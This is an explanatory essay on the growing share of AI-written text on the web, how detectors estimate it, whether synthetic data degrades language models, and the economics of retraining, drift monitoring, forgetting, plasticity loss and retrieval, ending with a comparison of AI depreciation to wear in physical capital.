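Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) provides a widely reported estimate. The study ran a detector, a program that looks for signs of AI writing, on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. The detector flagged 10% of the pages in the last snapshot. Many pages in that snapshot were older than ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022, so AI could hardly have written them. Among pages dated after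 the release, the detector flagged 35%.

Only 10% to 15% of pages in a snapshot give a publication date, and they aren't a random selection, so the 35% may not hold for all new pages. However, *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found the same share with a different study design. It sampled websites by the month the Internet Archive first saved them, and its detector classified about 35% of new English-language websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

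The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 5.1 million pages in many languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and corrected the results for detector errors.

| Study | Pages counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages in a snapshot | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
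| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |

All of these figures include human writing that AI has edited, so they overstate how much text AI wrote from scratch.

AI text is much more common in some parts of the web than others. Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of American university and government pages. They also ranked sites by how many important sites link to them. The share was 11.6% for the best-connected group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% for the least connected, which is mostly small businesses, local organizations and personal sites.

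The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Visokay and colleagues report that the company Graphite found AI's share of newly published English articles to be roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. The overall share can still rise when the share of new articles is stable, because new pages gradually make up more of the web. But the two findings are not fully consistent, because a stable share of new articles doesn't explain why the rise sped up.

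### How detectors work and how often they are wrong

All three studies used detectors from the company Pangram. These are classifiers trained on text labeled as human or AI writing, and they pick up patterns in word choice and sentence structure that are more common in one than in the other. Other detectors, such as Binoculars, need no labeled examples. Binoculars uses two language models to measure how predictable a text is, since AI writing tends to be more predictable than human writing.

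Detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text. If both error rates are known, one can correct for them:

AI share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Visokay and colleagues estimated the false-alarm rate from pages collected before 2022, when there was very little AI text online. Pangram's open model flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages. On test collections of fully AI-generated English text, it caught about 72.5%. Suppose AI wrote 330 out of 1,000 pages. The detector would flag about 239 of those and about 30 of the 670 human pages, for a total of 269. The formula then recovers the original share:

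(0.269 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045) ≈ 0.33

Visokay and colleagues' own method uses separate error rates for different kinds of page, but it faces the same difficulty. Nobody knows the detection rate on real web pages, and on the English test collections it ranged from 66% to 100%. With 269 pages flagged, the AI share would be 36% at the lower rate and 23% at the higher. The published range for English-only pages, 32.2% to 33.4%, therefore looks too narrow.

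The figures for other languages are even less reliable. The same detector identified only 36% of AI text in a multilingual test, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the test collections covered.

Detection errors may also explain part of the gap between Pew's 10% and the 33% for English pages, although both studies used the same open model on Common Crawl pages from the same summer. Bestvater and colleagues didn't correct for AI text that the detector missed, and they used a cut-off that flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. A stricter cut-off usually misses more AI text. With a detection rate of 72.5%, the formula would raise their 10% only to about 13%. The estimate would reach 33% only if the detector missed more than 70% of AI pages. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which probably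 affected the result, but neither study explains the whole gap.

False alarms are unlikely to account for much of the rise since 2022. When Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram's newer commercial detector on 20,100 pages from before 2022, it flagged two. But the three studies don't independently confirm one another, because Pangram's detectors could miss the same kinds of text in all three. Visokay and colleagues also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on English and bilingual pages, but they estimated that it was barely better than chance on real web pages.

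### From web pages to training tokens

The figure of a quarter applies to web pages, and the share of synthetic text in a model's training data may be different because developers leave out most of what crawlers collect. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), Common Crawl probably contains more than 100 trillion tokens, while a typical language model trains on between 200 billion and 20 trillion, some of which come from other sources.

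*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how one team filtered 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They removed duplicates and low-quality pages, which left 15 trillion tokens, and then selected the most educational pages, a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens. A dataset that combines so many snapshots also contains a lot of text from before ChatGPT, so the share of AI text in the latest snapshot is a poor estimate of the share in the whole dataset.

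Page length and filtering can make AI's share of the training words higher or lower than its share of the pages. Suppose 25 of every 100 pages are AI-written and contain 500 words each, while the other 75 contain 1,000 words each. AI then accounts for 25% of the pages but only 14% of the words. If a filter keeps a tenth of the AI pages and a fifth of the human ones, AI's share of the words falls to about 8%. If the filter selects for smooth prose and instead keeps a fifth of the AI pages and a tenth of the human ones, the share rises to 25%.

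Filters can miss even nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked at Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of meaningless generated pages. Two Common Crawl snapshots contained 36 pages from one such maze, and one of those pages ended up in FineWeb. FineWeb's language filter had classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. The other 35 pages were left out, but the sample is too small to show that filtering works well, and well-written chatbot text is probably harder to filter out than nonsense.

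### Has AI text on the web made models worse?

One way to test the effect of AI text is to train identical models on web crawls from different years and compare their scores. The FineWeb team used a similar method to choose filters. They trained models on 28 billion tokens each from a 2019 snapshot and kept three filters that together removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%. Differences between years are harder to interpret, because a 2025 crawl has more AI text but also newer facts and a different mix of websites. If the model trained on the 2025 crawl scored higher, the newer facts might have outweighed some harm from the AI text.

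Thomas and colleagues' single-year models showed no sign that recent web text had become poor training material, since models trained on newer text performed better on older text than models trained on older text did on newer text. But the study didn't separate the effect of AI text from the effect of time.

A more direct approach is to add a known amount of synthetic text. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, developed a way to screen whole collections for AI text before training. It looks for a narrow vocabulary, missing rare phrases and unusual agreement among several language models about how predictable each text is. When they fine-tuned a model on contaminated text, they found no loss of accuracy, but removing more text than was synthetic risked doing harm. Their experiments were small, and because the synthetic text came from a single generation of models, they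 can't show what happens when the process repeats.

### Rephrased text and invented textbooks

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* describes a much larger experiment by researchers at Meta and elsewhere. They trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, with up to 3 billion weights and 200 billion tokens of data. They compared ordinary web text with three kinds of synthetic text:

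- web pages that a model had rewritten in clear, Wikipedia-like English
- web pages that a model had turned into questions and answers
- new textbook chapters that a model had written about topics found on the web

Mistral 7B, a small open model, produced all three. The researchers then measured each trained model's loss on text from Wikipedia and 14 other kinds of English source.

| Training data | Loss compared with web text alone |
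|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | No clear improvement |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Better |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Worse |

With large amounts of data, the mixture with one third rephrased text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was usually around 30%. For textbooks, the best share was often under 5% in small training runs and grew with scale.

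Larger models didn't always produce better training data. Text from an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 was more useful than text from a 3-billion-weight version. Text from the 70-billion-weight version was no more useful than text from the 8-billion one, and its Wikipedia-style text was worse.

The researchers also estimated what would happen with more data by fitting the formula

loss = B / D^β + E

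where D is the number of training tokens and B, β and E are fitted numbers. As D grows, the first term shrinks toward zero, so E is the lowest loss that more data could achieve. For a 1-billion-weight model, a curve fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the results at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%. The researchers then extended the curves to 8 trillion tokens, 40 times beyond their largest run, so those predictions are much less certain. A similar extrapolation for model size suggested that larger models tolerate a high share of synthetic data less well.

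When the researchers fitted a formula that allowed for both data and model size, every mixture of web and synthetic text had a lower estimated E than web text alone. *Strong Model Collapse* predicts instead that even a small fixed share of flawed synthetic data raises the lowest achievable error. But that theory assumes the real data is exactly what the model should learn, whereas the web text here was unfiltered and the researchers tested the models on other sources. Rewriting messy pages may therefore have cleaned the data, and some of the benefit might disappear in a comparison with a well-filtered collection such as FineWeb. The rephrased pages also kept much of the human-written information from the originals, while the textbooks depended more on what Mistral 7B had learned in training.

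The researchers see signs of model collapse because synthetic textbooks raised the loss, especially in smaller training runs. But a one-third share of textbooks eventually helped, so the results don't show that invented text is harmful in every amount.

All of these experiments involved one round of training, so they can't show what would happen if the new model then rewrote web text to train the next one.

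### Three rounds of fine-tuning

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, did repeat the process, though for only three rounds. They fine-tuned existing models with 410 million to 12 billion weights on data that was up to 50% synthetic. They didn't check or filter the synthetic examples. After one round, their 6.9-billion-weight model had these scores out of 100:

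| Task | No synthetic data | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 58.3 | 57.1 | 54.2 | 49.1 |
| Mathematics | 24.1 | 22.8 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Factual questions | 36.7 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Reading | 68.2 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 60.3 |
| Programming | 18.9 | 17.6 | 14.7 | 10.4 |

Du and colleagues call 20% a safe level, but the synthetic examples replaced real ones, so some of the decline may have come from having less real data. The 20% figure also applies only to unchecked answers. A model learns the wrong method from a wrong solution to a math problem, whereas a rephrased web page can still be accurate.

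Larger models appeared to be less affected in relative terms. With 30% synthetic data, the smallest model lost 38% of its math score and the largest lost 16%. The largest model lost more percentage points (4.5 against 3.1) because it started with a much higher score.

The paper also reports two different math scores for what seems to be the same experiment. After one round with 30% synthetic data, the score is 19.3 in the table above but 23.8 in another table. This undermines one of the main findings, that a model's confidence becomes unreliable before its accuracy falls, because a score of 19.3 would mean that accuracy had already fallen sharply in the first round. The study is therefore weak evidence for any exact safe limit.

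### Distillation and other deliberate uses

Developers also use synthetic data on purpose, usually with more quality control than in that experiment. Du and colleagues describe several examples:

- STaR has a model solve problems and keeps the reasoning only when the final answer is correct.
- Self-Instruct turned 175 example instructions into 52,000 new ones, which helped models learn to follow instructions.
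- Constitutional AI trains a model on its own critiques of its answers, guided by written principles.

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. For example, explanations from GPT-4 made up about 40% of the training mixture for Orca, a model with 13 billion weights. The explanations showed the steps behind an answer, so Orca could learn more from each example than it could from the answer alone.

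Training on a stronger model's answers can help a weaker model catch up, because the teacher's answers are often better than anything the student could have written. In most collapse experiments, by contrast, each model learns from one that is no better than itself. A student may still learn its teacher's mistakes, and copying alone gives it no reliable way to overtake the teacher. A company that wants to lead therefore needs another source of improvement, such as new human data or answers that it can check.

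AI can also help choose human text. To build the educational part of FineWeb, researchers asked Llama 3 to score 460,000 web pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to apply similar scores to the whole collection. Models trained on the selected pages scored 37% instead of 33% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 57% instead of 46% on ARC, a set of science questions. The synthetic data consisted only of scores, so the models were not trained on Llama's writing, but its preferences could still affect them through the choice of pages. The selection favored education, history and politics, and reduced the share of pages about business, entertainment and travel.

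### What progress in leading models can show

The best AI models have kept improving since 2022, while the share of web pages containing AI text rose from almost nothing to about a quarter. This is good evidence against a sudden, general collapse, but it doesn't show that the AI text did no harm. Over the same years, companies used more computing power, improved their training methods and filtered their data. Meta, for example, filtered Llama 3's training data with a classifier like FineWeb's. If AI text made models slightly worse, these changes could easily have hidden the effect. Measuring it would require training a second model in the same way without the AI text.

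Overall scores, like average loss, can also hide that a model has lost rare knowledge. Tests with one right answer are particularly poor at detecting a loss of variety. Two models that solve every problem in a math exam get the same score, even if one uses several methods and the other only one. That difference could matter if developers trained the next model on these solutions.

### Evidence of lost diversity

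Dolezal and colleagues measured diversity directly by comparing the meanings of web pages. They used a model that turns each page into a list of numbers, with similar lists for pages with similar meanings. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.070 between two AI pages and 0.053 between two other pages. The AI pages were 33% more alike, but both figures are low because two random web pages usually have little in common.

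The pages as a whole also became more alike in months with more AI text. However, part of the difference could come from what people use AI for. If businesses mostly use it for marketing, their pages would resemble one another even if people had written them.

The researchers found no significant loss of variety in writing style and no significant rise in factual errors. But they had only 33 months of data, so a correlation had to be above about 0.34 to count as significant. The correlation for style was 0.24, which does not rule out a moderate effect. Their style measure compared which three-character sequences appeared in each text, so it could easily miss a repeated turn of phrase.

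Bestvater and colleagues looked at some of these habits in pages published after ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes and a group of words that AI models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "tapestry", both became about twice as common. The pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled but was still rare. Some of the increase may come from people picking up these habits, and filtering out AI text wouldn't remove their writing from future training data.

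There is less evidence about diversity in the models themselves. In the Meta experiment, synthetic text had a slightly narrower range of words than web text, but mixing some of it in still reduced the loss. In Du and colleagues' math experiment with 30% synthetic data, a measure of variety in the model's answers fell from 0.72 to 0.58 over three rounds. These figures come from the table with the conflicting math score. Less variety is not always a fault in math, but a fall of that size would matter more in a model that people use for stories or research ideas.

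## Retraining and other upkeep

The owner of an AI model, like the owner of a truck, has to decide how much upkeep is worth paying for. The owner can pay to retrain the model on newer data, or leave its weights unchanged and give it current documents as input.

### The simplest retraining rule

Suppose each retraining costs c, and the losses from using an old model instead of a newly trained one grow at a steady rate a. A model that is t months old then costs its owner a × t a month in extra errors. Over T months these losses add up to aT²/2. Adding the cost of one retraining and dividing by T gives the average cost of retraining every T months:

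cost per month = c/T + aT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + a/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2c/a)

If retraining costs $50,000 and the monthly loss grows by $1,000 every month, the best interval is √(100,000/1,000) = 10 months.

| Months between retrainings | Retraining, per month | Extra errors, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
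| 2 | $25,000 | $1,000 | $26,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $2,500 | $12,500 |
| 10 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 20 | $2,500 | $10,000 | $12,500 |
| 40 | $1,250 | $20,000 | $21,250 |

Retraining at half or twice the ideal interval raises the total by only 25%, so rough estimates of c and a are good enough. If drift becomes four times as fast, the best interval only halves. A model near the end of its planned life may not be worth retraining. Retraining once, halfway through a remaining life of H months, saves aH²/4, which is more than c only if H is above 2√(c/a), or about 14 months in this example.

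The loss has to be measured against a newly trained model, because errors can also rise when the cases become harder, as when more low-income people apply for loans. If that is the only reason errors rise, a is zero and retraining does not help. Valavi and colleagues argue that a company should retrain more often as it grows and collects data faster, because a large dataset loses a larger share of its value than a small one of the same age.

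### When the rule fails

The rule assumes that losses grow steadily, but some models work well for a year and then suddenly fail. If a model is retrained every ten months, a failure at a random time would go uncorrected for five months on average, and retraining shortly before the failure would be wasted.

*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) offers a different rule for this situation. The owner estimates the probability that the world has changed, and retrains when

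probability of a change > cost of retraining / cost of keeping an outdated model

If retraining costs $50,000 and an undetected change would cost $200,000, the owner should retrain once the probability of such a change passes 25%. The owner can raise this estimate around known events, such as a price change or a new policy. A hospital insurer that knows when a billing rule will change can retrain without waiting for errors to appear.

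Late labels add a cost that no retraining schedule can remove. Suppose a lender learns about defaults six months late. Every new model is then already six months out of date when it goes into use, and the monthly cost becomes c/T + a(6 + T/2). The best interval is still ten months, but the lender pays an extra $6,000 a month. If drift speeds up, the lender also finds out six months late.

Drift can also reverse. If customers behave differently in summer and winter, a model trained in August may do worse in December than one trained the previous December. Training on a full year of data, with the month as an input, may help more than frequent retraining. Retraining can also do harm when the model has altered the outcomes in its own training data, as with the hospital alerts that made patients look less at risk.

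### What to monitor

Owners can look for drift in the inputs, the outcomes or the model's errors. Inputs are available immediately. One common check on them, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the shares of old and new values that fall below each possible point and takes the largest gap. But a change in the inputs often does no harm. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, ran this test on 590,000 card transactions and found that 190 of the 428 input variables had clearly shifted, when chance alone would produce fewer than one. Yet the fraud model's performance did not consistently fall. Vela and colleagues also advise against using data drift alone to trigger retraining.

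Even harmful drift may not affect the cases that matter to the owner. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts house prices, after prices have changed for studio apartments but not for mansions. If nearly all the model's users ask about mansions, retraining it would waste money.

Outcomes, such as the monthly default rate, are simple to track but can mislead, as in the earlier loan example. Errors are the most direct evidence, but measuring them requires labels. ADWIN, a widely used detector, keeps a window of recent errors, divides it into an older and a newer part, and raises an alarm if their averages differ by more than chance would explain.

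None of these checks shows how much a new model would help. To find out, the owner can train a trial model on recent data and compare it with the deployed model on the same new cases. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) similarly uses the gap between the deployed model and a "shadow" version as a signal for when to retrain.

### Fixed schedules and alarms

In simulations by Dasari, retraining on a fixed schedule worked better than retraining after an alarm when the model stayed fixed between retrainings and the change was sudden or gradual. In one experiment, a simple linear model handled a stream of 10,000 cases, and the relation between inputs and answers changed halfway through. Each policy could retrain the model at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The table shows accuracy after the change, averaged over these limits and over several delays between deciding to retrain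 and putting the new model into use.

| When to retrain | Sudden change | Gradual change | Change that keeps reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN raises an alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold mostly reacted to noise. It used about two thirds or more of its retrainings before anything had changed. In the runs with sudden change and short delays, it used all of them, an average of 11.7, before the change came. ADWIN often missed gradual change because the newer errors were never much worse than the slightly older ones. The two alarms' lead under reversing drift was too small to be statistically reliable.

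The design somewhat favored the fixed schedule. Because there was only one change, at the midpoint, and a hard limit on the number of retrainings, a fixed schedule always had about half its retrainings left when the change came. A false alarm, however, used up a retraining that the model would need later. A company that can pay for an extra retraining would lose less from a false alarm.

Dasari also tested models that adjusted their weights slightly after every case. Their accuracy was 77.1% with retraining on a fixed schedule and 77.4% with no retraining, so retraining made almost no difference. These updates may work less well in practice, because the simulation revealed each correct answer immediately after the prediction. One of the datasets consisted of loans, and a real lender would have to wait months or years for those answers.

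A retraining policy should also respond to cost, which a drift detector can't do. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, measure a policy by

total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods

where α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction wrong for one period. Their method looks at how earlier models aged, forecasts the errors of the current model and of possible replacements, and compares cautious estimates of the total cost with and without retraining.

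On a dataset of Australian electricity prices, the best possible schedule, worked out with knowledge of the future, retrained 5.6 times on average when the cost of retraining was low (α = 0.1). The forecasting method retrained 2.5 times and ADWIN once. When the cost was high (α = 0.9), the best schedule never retrained, the forecasting method retrained in about one run in ten, and ADWIN still retrained once. The forecasting method had the lowest cost of the practical methods on six of seven datasets and was a close second on the other.

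Some recent evidence for learned policies is weaker. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli V and Ji (2026) report that a learned policy for updating a flight-delay model cut computing time by 88% (about two seconds in total) compared with a fixed schedule and raised the F1 score from 0.17 to 0.21. F1 combines the share of delays that a model predicts with the share of its delay predictions that are correct. Because about 17.5% of the flights were late, predicting a delay for every flight would have scored higher, at about 0.30.

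### Continuing to train a language model

Training a large language model from scratch is expensive, so c is high. A developer can lower it by continuing to train the old model on new text. Apple researchers and others tested this in *TiC-LM*, using 114 monthly snapshots of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights on the first month, then updated them on each later month in order. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch with data cutoffs about two years apart, each on all the months up to its cutoff.

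They also varied the amount of replay, which means mixing old text in with the new. In the table, a positive figure means higher perplexity than that of a model trained from scratch on data through July 2024. All three updated models used the same learning-rate schedule, which made smaller adjustments as the years passed.

| Training method | Older months | Current month | Future months |
|---|---|---|---|
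| Updated with new text only | +6.0% | −0.2% | +16.0% |
| Updated with half new text, half old | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
| Updated with an equal share from every month so far | −0.3% | +5.1% | +18.1% |
| Trained from scratch every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

When trained on half new and half old text, the updated model almost matched the retrained series on older months and beat it on current ones, partly because the retrained series went two years between updates. Using an equal share of text from every month worked less well because new text made up less than 1% of the mixture by the end.

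The updated model was trained on 440 billion tokens over the whole period, while the seven separate models needed 1.16 trillion, or 2.6 times as many. This saving depends on needing an up-to-date model throughout the decade. The last of the seven took 220 billion tokens, so a developer who needed a single model in 2024 would have needed fewer tokens by starting from scratch. That last model also averaged slightly higher across 22 general tests, scoring 50.6 against 50.1 for the best of the updated models.

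The best amount of replay depended on the subject. For documentation of current versions of NumPy, a Python library from the 1990s, a mixture with half old text cut perplexity from about 7% above the comparison model's to 4% above. For PyTorch, which came out in 2016, the same mixture raised perplexity from about the comparison model's level to 3% above, because much of the old text predated PyTorch. A developer who uses one mixture for every subject will therefore serve some users worse than others.

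### Forgetting old skills

Models updated only on new text got worse at older text because training changes weights that the old knowledge also depends on, and nothing in the new examples penalizes the model for losing that knowledge. This is called catastrophic forgetting, though the loss is often modest.

Training only a small number of weights doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports substantial forgetting even when the number of trained weights was less than 1% of the original model's. Penalizing answers that differed from the original model's greatly reduced the forgetting, and the model could still learn the new task.

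How much a model forgets may depend mostly on how far its new answers are from its old ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. Fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning could reach similar scores on the new task, but fine-tuning caused much more forgetting. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so the model tends to stay close to what it already does, whereas example answers can pull it toward correct answers very different from its own.

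They tested this explanation on a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so an image could have several correct answers. When they chose example answers as close as possible to the network's existing ones, fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for this network and 71% for the language models.

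Average scores can hide forgetting, since a model that loses ten facts and gains ten others gets the same score. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted the questions that models answered correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly afterwards. Across nearly 30 combinations of model and training method, it found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with larger losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models usually forgot less.

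Some of this forgetting may not be real. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 four-option answers and guesses the other 40. It guesses about 10 correctly and scores about 70. If it guesses again after training, an average of 7.5 answers will go from right to wrong even though it has forgotten nothing. Harmon and colleagues' correction for guessing would subtract only 3. They also found that some specialized models followed instructions less well. One programming model, for example, would answer a question about presidents and then add computer code, which made the answer harder to extract.

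### Loss of plasticity

A network that has been trained extensively can also become worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned before. Loss of plasticity is the nearest thing in AI to mechanical wear, because it builds up as training repeatedly changes the same weights. Answering questions doesn't cause it, so a frozen model is unaffected.

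*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that a neural network can get worse at learning new tasks as it is trained on more of them. A network learned to tell apart one pair of image categories, such as cats and houses, then moved on to another pair, and so on for thousands of tasks. Each task had 1,200 training images and was about as hard as the last. On early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

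In another experiment, a network learned to recognize five categories of image, then five more at a time, up to 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same categories, but its relative performance started to decline after 40 categories. By the end, its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting was not the cause, because the network kept training on the old categories.

The most dramatic failure was in a simulated ant trained to walk by reinforcement learning. Even when the floor never changed, the ant improved for about 3 million training steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps, it failed in every attempt.

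In these networks, many units (the small calculators that make up a network) had become almost inactive, and others had become too similar to one another. The weights had also grown, which makes a network harder to change. New networks start with small random weights, whose variety seems to help them learn.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, restores some of that variety during training:

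1. It scores each unit by the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps.
2. From time to time, it resets the incoming weights of the lowest-scoring unit to small random values.
3. It sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the reset unit doesn't disturb what the network already does.
4. It protects the unit from another reset until it has had time to become useful.

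In the experiment with 100 categories, the method replaced about one unit per 200 training steps in a layer of 512 units, and it eliminated the loss of plasticity. Penalizing large weights also helped in many cases. A developer can also avoid the loss by starting again with a new network.

These networks were small, and the repeated changes of task were artificial. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The researchers trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens each time, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy.

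Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, but the decline started later in larger ones. The two smallest began getting worse after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million weights after the seventh. The largest at first improved by more than 1.5% on the researchers' measure, because knowing other languages helped. Three small models trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages also lost plasticity in the end, so sudden changes of task can't be the only cause. Inactive units don't fully explain the loss either, because the 12-million-weight model kept getting worse after its share of inactive units had stopped rising.

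The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

number of 5-billion-token tasks = 0.000013 × (number of weights)^0.8269

Doubling a model's size lets it train on about 1.8 times as many tokens before the decline. The formula predicts the decline at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights, 4.5 trillion for 3 billion weights and 9 trillion for 7 billion. The longest *TiC-LM* runs used less than a tenth of the 4.5 trillion, so the formula predicts no decline in them. Some commercial models have trained on 15 trillion tokens, but these predictions are for models far larger than any in the experiment.

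Some evidence comes from larger models. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of a 1-billion-weight model trained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version with more training did over 2% worse on several standard tests. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat this as loss of plasticity, but Springer and colleagues argue that longer training makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. A model could therefore do worse because fine-tuning damages what it already knows, even if it can still learn.

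### Giving a frozen model current documents

Retrieval updates a model's answers without changing its weights. A program searches a collection of documents for passages that seem relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer using the passages and what it learned in training. If a law changes, the owner only has to replace a document, which can take minutes.

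This can restore much of the lost accuracy. Giving GPT-5.1 the current text of amended German laws raised its share of correct conclusions from 40% to 83%. In Cipollone and colleagues' software tests, descriptions of the functions programmers needed also helped.

In both studies the researchers supplied the right material, so scores would probably be lower with a real search. Suppose a search finds the current law for 80% of questions, and GPT-5.1 answers the rest from memory as accurately as before. Its overall score would be 0.8 × 83% + 0.2 × 40%, or about 74%. If the search returned the old law instead of nothing, the score could be even lower, because the document would seem to confirm the model's outdated answer.

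A model may also repeat its stored answer when the input points to a different one. Phan and Nguyen's models often gave the old Vietnamese province even when their instructions contained the current date. The instructions didn't name the new province, so this only partly tests retrieval. A stricter test would give the model a document that contradicts what it learned and count how often its answer follows the document. The German results don't show how often models ignore the new law, because a wrong answer could also come from misapplying it.

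Some systems search only when the model requests it, and a model with an outdated fact may not request a search. Searching for every question avoids this but makes each answer slower and more expensive. Retrieval also does little for a fraud model whose learned patterns no longer match what criminals do, because the answer isn't in any document.

Where retrieval works, it makes retraining less urgent. In the earlier example, if retrieval cut the growth in monthly losses from $1,000 to $250, the best interval between retrainings would rise from 10 months to 20, and the average cost would fall from $10,000 a month to $5,000. The owner would also have to pay for the searches and keep the documents up to date.

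## How the decay of AI systems differs from wear in physical capital

Farach and colleagues argue for treating AI as a separate factor of production, partly because of how it depreciates. In a table of economic properties, they describe the depreciation of capital as "predictable, physical wear" and that of AI as "volatile". But they count software as capital in the same table, and software doesn't wear physically. Machines also become obsolete, which has little to do with wear and can be hard to predict. Comparing a model with a machine one feature at a time helps show what is special about AI.

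### The effects of use and age

A truck wears out through use and age, as driving wears down its tires and its body rusts even in the garage. Neither use nor age changes a frozen model's weights, but the model can become outdated when the task it was trained for changes. A chess model will play just as well in 2050 if somebody can still run the file, because the rules of chess will probably be the same. A fraud model may be out of date within months because criminals change their methods.

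A buyer can learn a lot about a truck from its age and mileage, but little about a model from its age without also knowing how fast the data it is used on changes. Two hospitals could install the same model on the same day and get very different results a year later, if only one of them bought new scanners.

Use can even help an AI company. Each delivery leaves a truck slightly worse, whereas a customer who corrects a chatbot's answer gives the developer an example for training the next version. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* represents this with a simple equation:

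yearly change in useful data = new data from use − μ × existing data

Here μ is the rate at which the data goes out of date. Suppose customers supply 1 million useful examples a year and μ is 0.2. The stock stops growing at 5 million examples, because 1 million then go out of date each year, as many as customers add. With twice as many customers, it would level off at 10 million. In the theory, a better model also attracts more customers, so a leading company can extend its lead over rivals if it gains data fast enough relative to the rate of loss.

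A frozen model doesn't benefit from this feedback until someone retrains it. Use can also spoil the data, as when hospital alerts prevent the outcomes that a new model needs to learn about. The chips that run a model do wear with use. The nearest equivalent inside the model is loss of plasticity, which comes from training rather than use.

### A fleet of trucks and a hundred copies of a model

Suppose a company has 100 trucks, and each has a 10% chance of breaking down beyond repair this year, independently of the others. Another company runs 100 copies of one AI model in 100 similar offices, and there is a 10% chance that some change in the world will make the model useless this year.

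| | 100 trucks | 100 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number lost | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of losing none | 0.003% | 90% |
| Chance of losing more than 20 | Under 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance of losing all 100 | Practically zero | 10% |

The average loss is the same, but the truck company can budget for about ten replacements a year, while the AI company will probably need none but might have to replace every copy at once. Adding copies of the same model doesn't smooth the decline the way adding trucks does, which is a good reason to expect AI depreciation to be less predictable.

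The difference between AI systems and physical capital is smaller when the offices using a model are not alike, because a change that ruins the model in one office may not matter in another. Using several different models would also spread the risk, though models trained on much of the same web text could share outdated facts. Machines can also fail together, as when a faulty brake design affects every truck a factory made that year.

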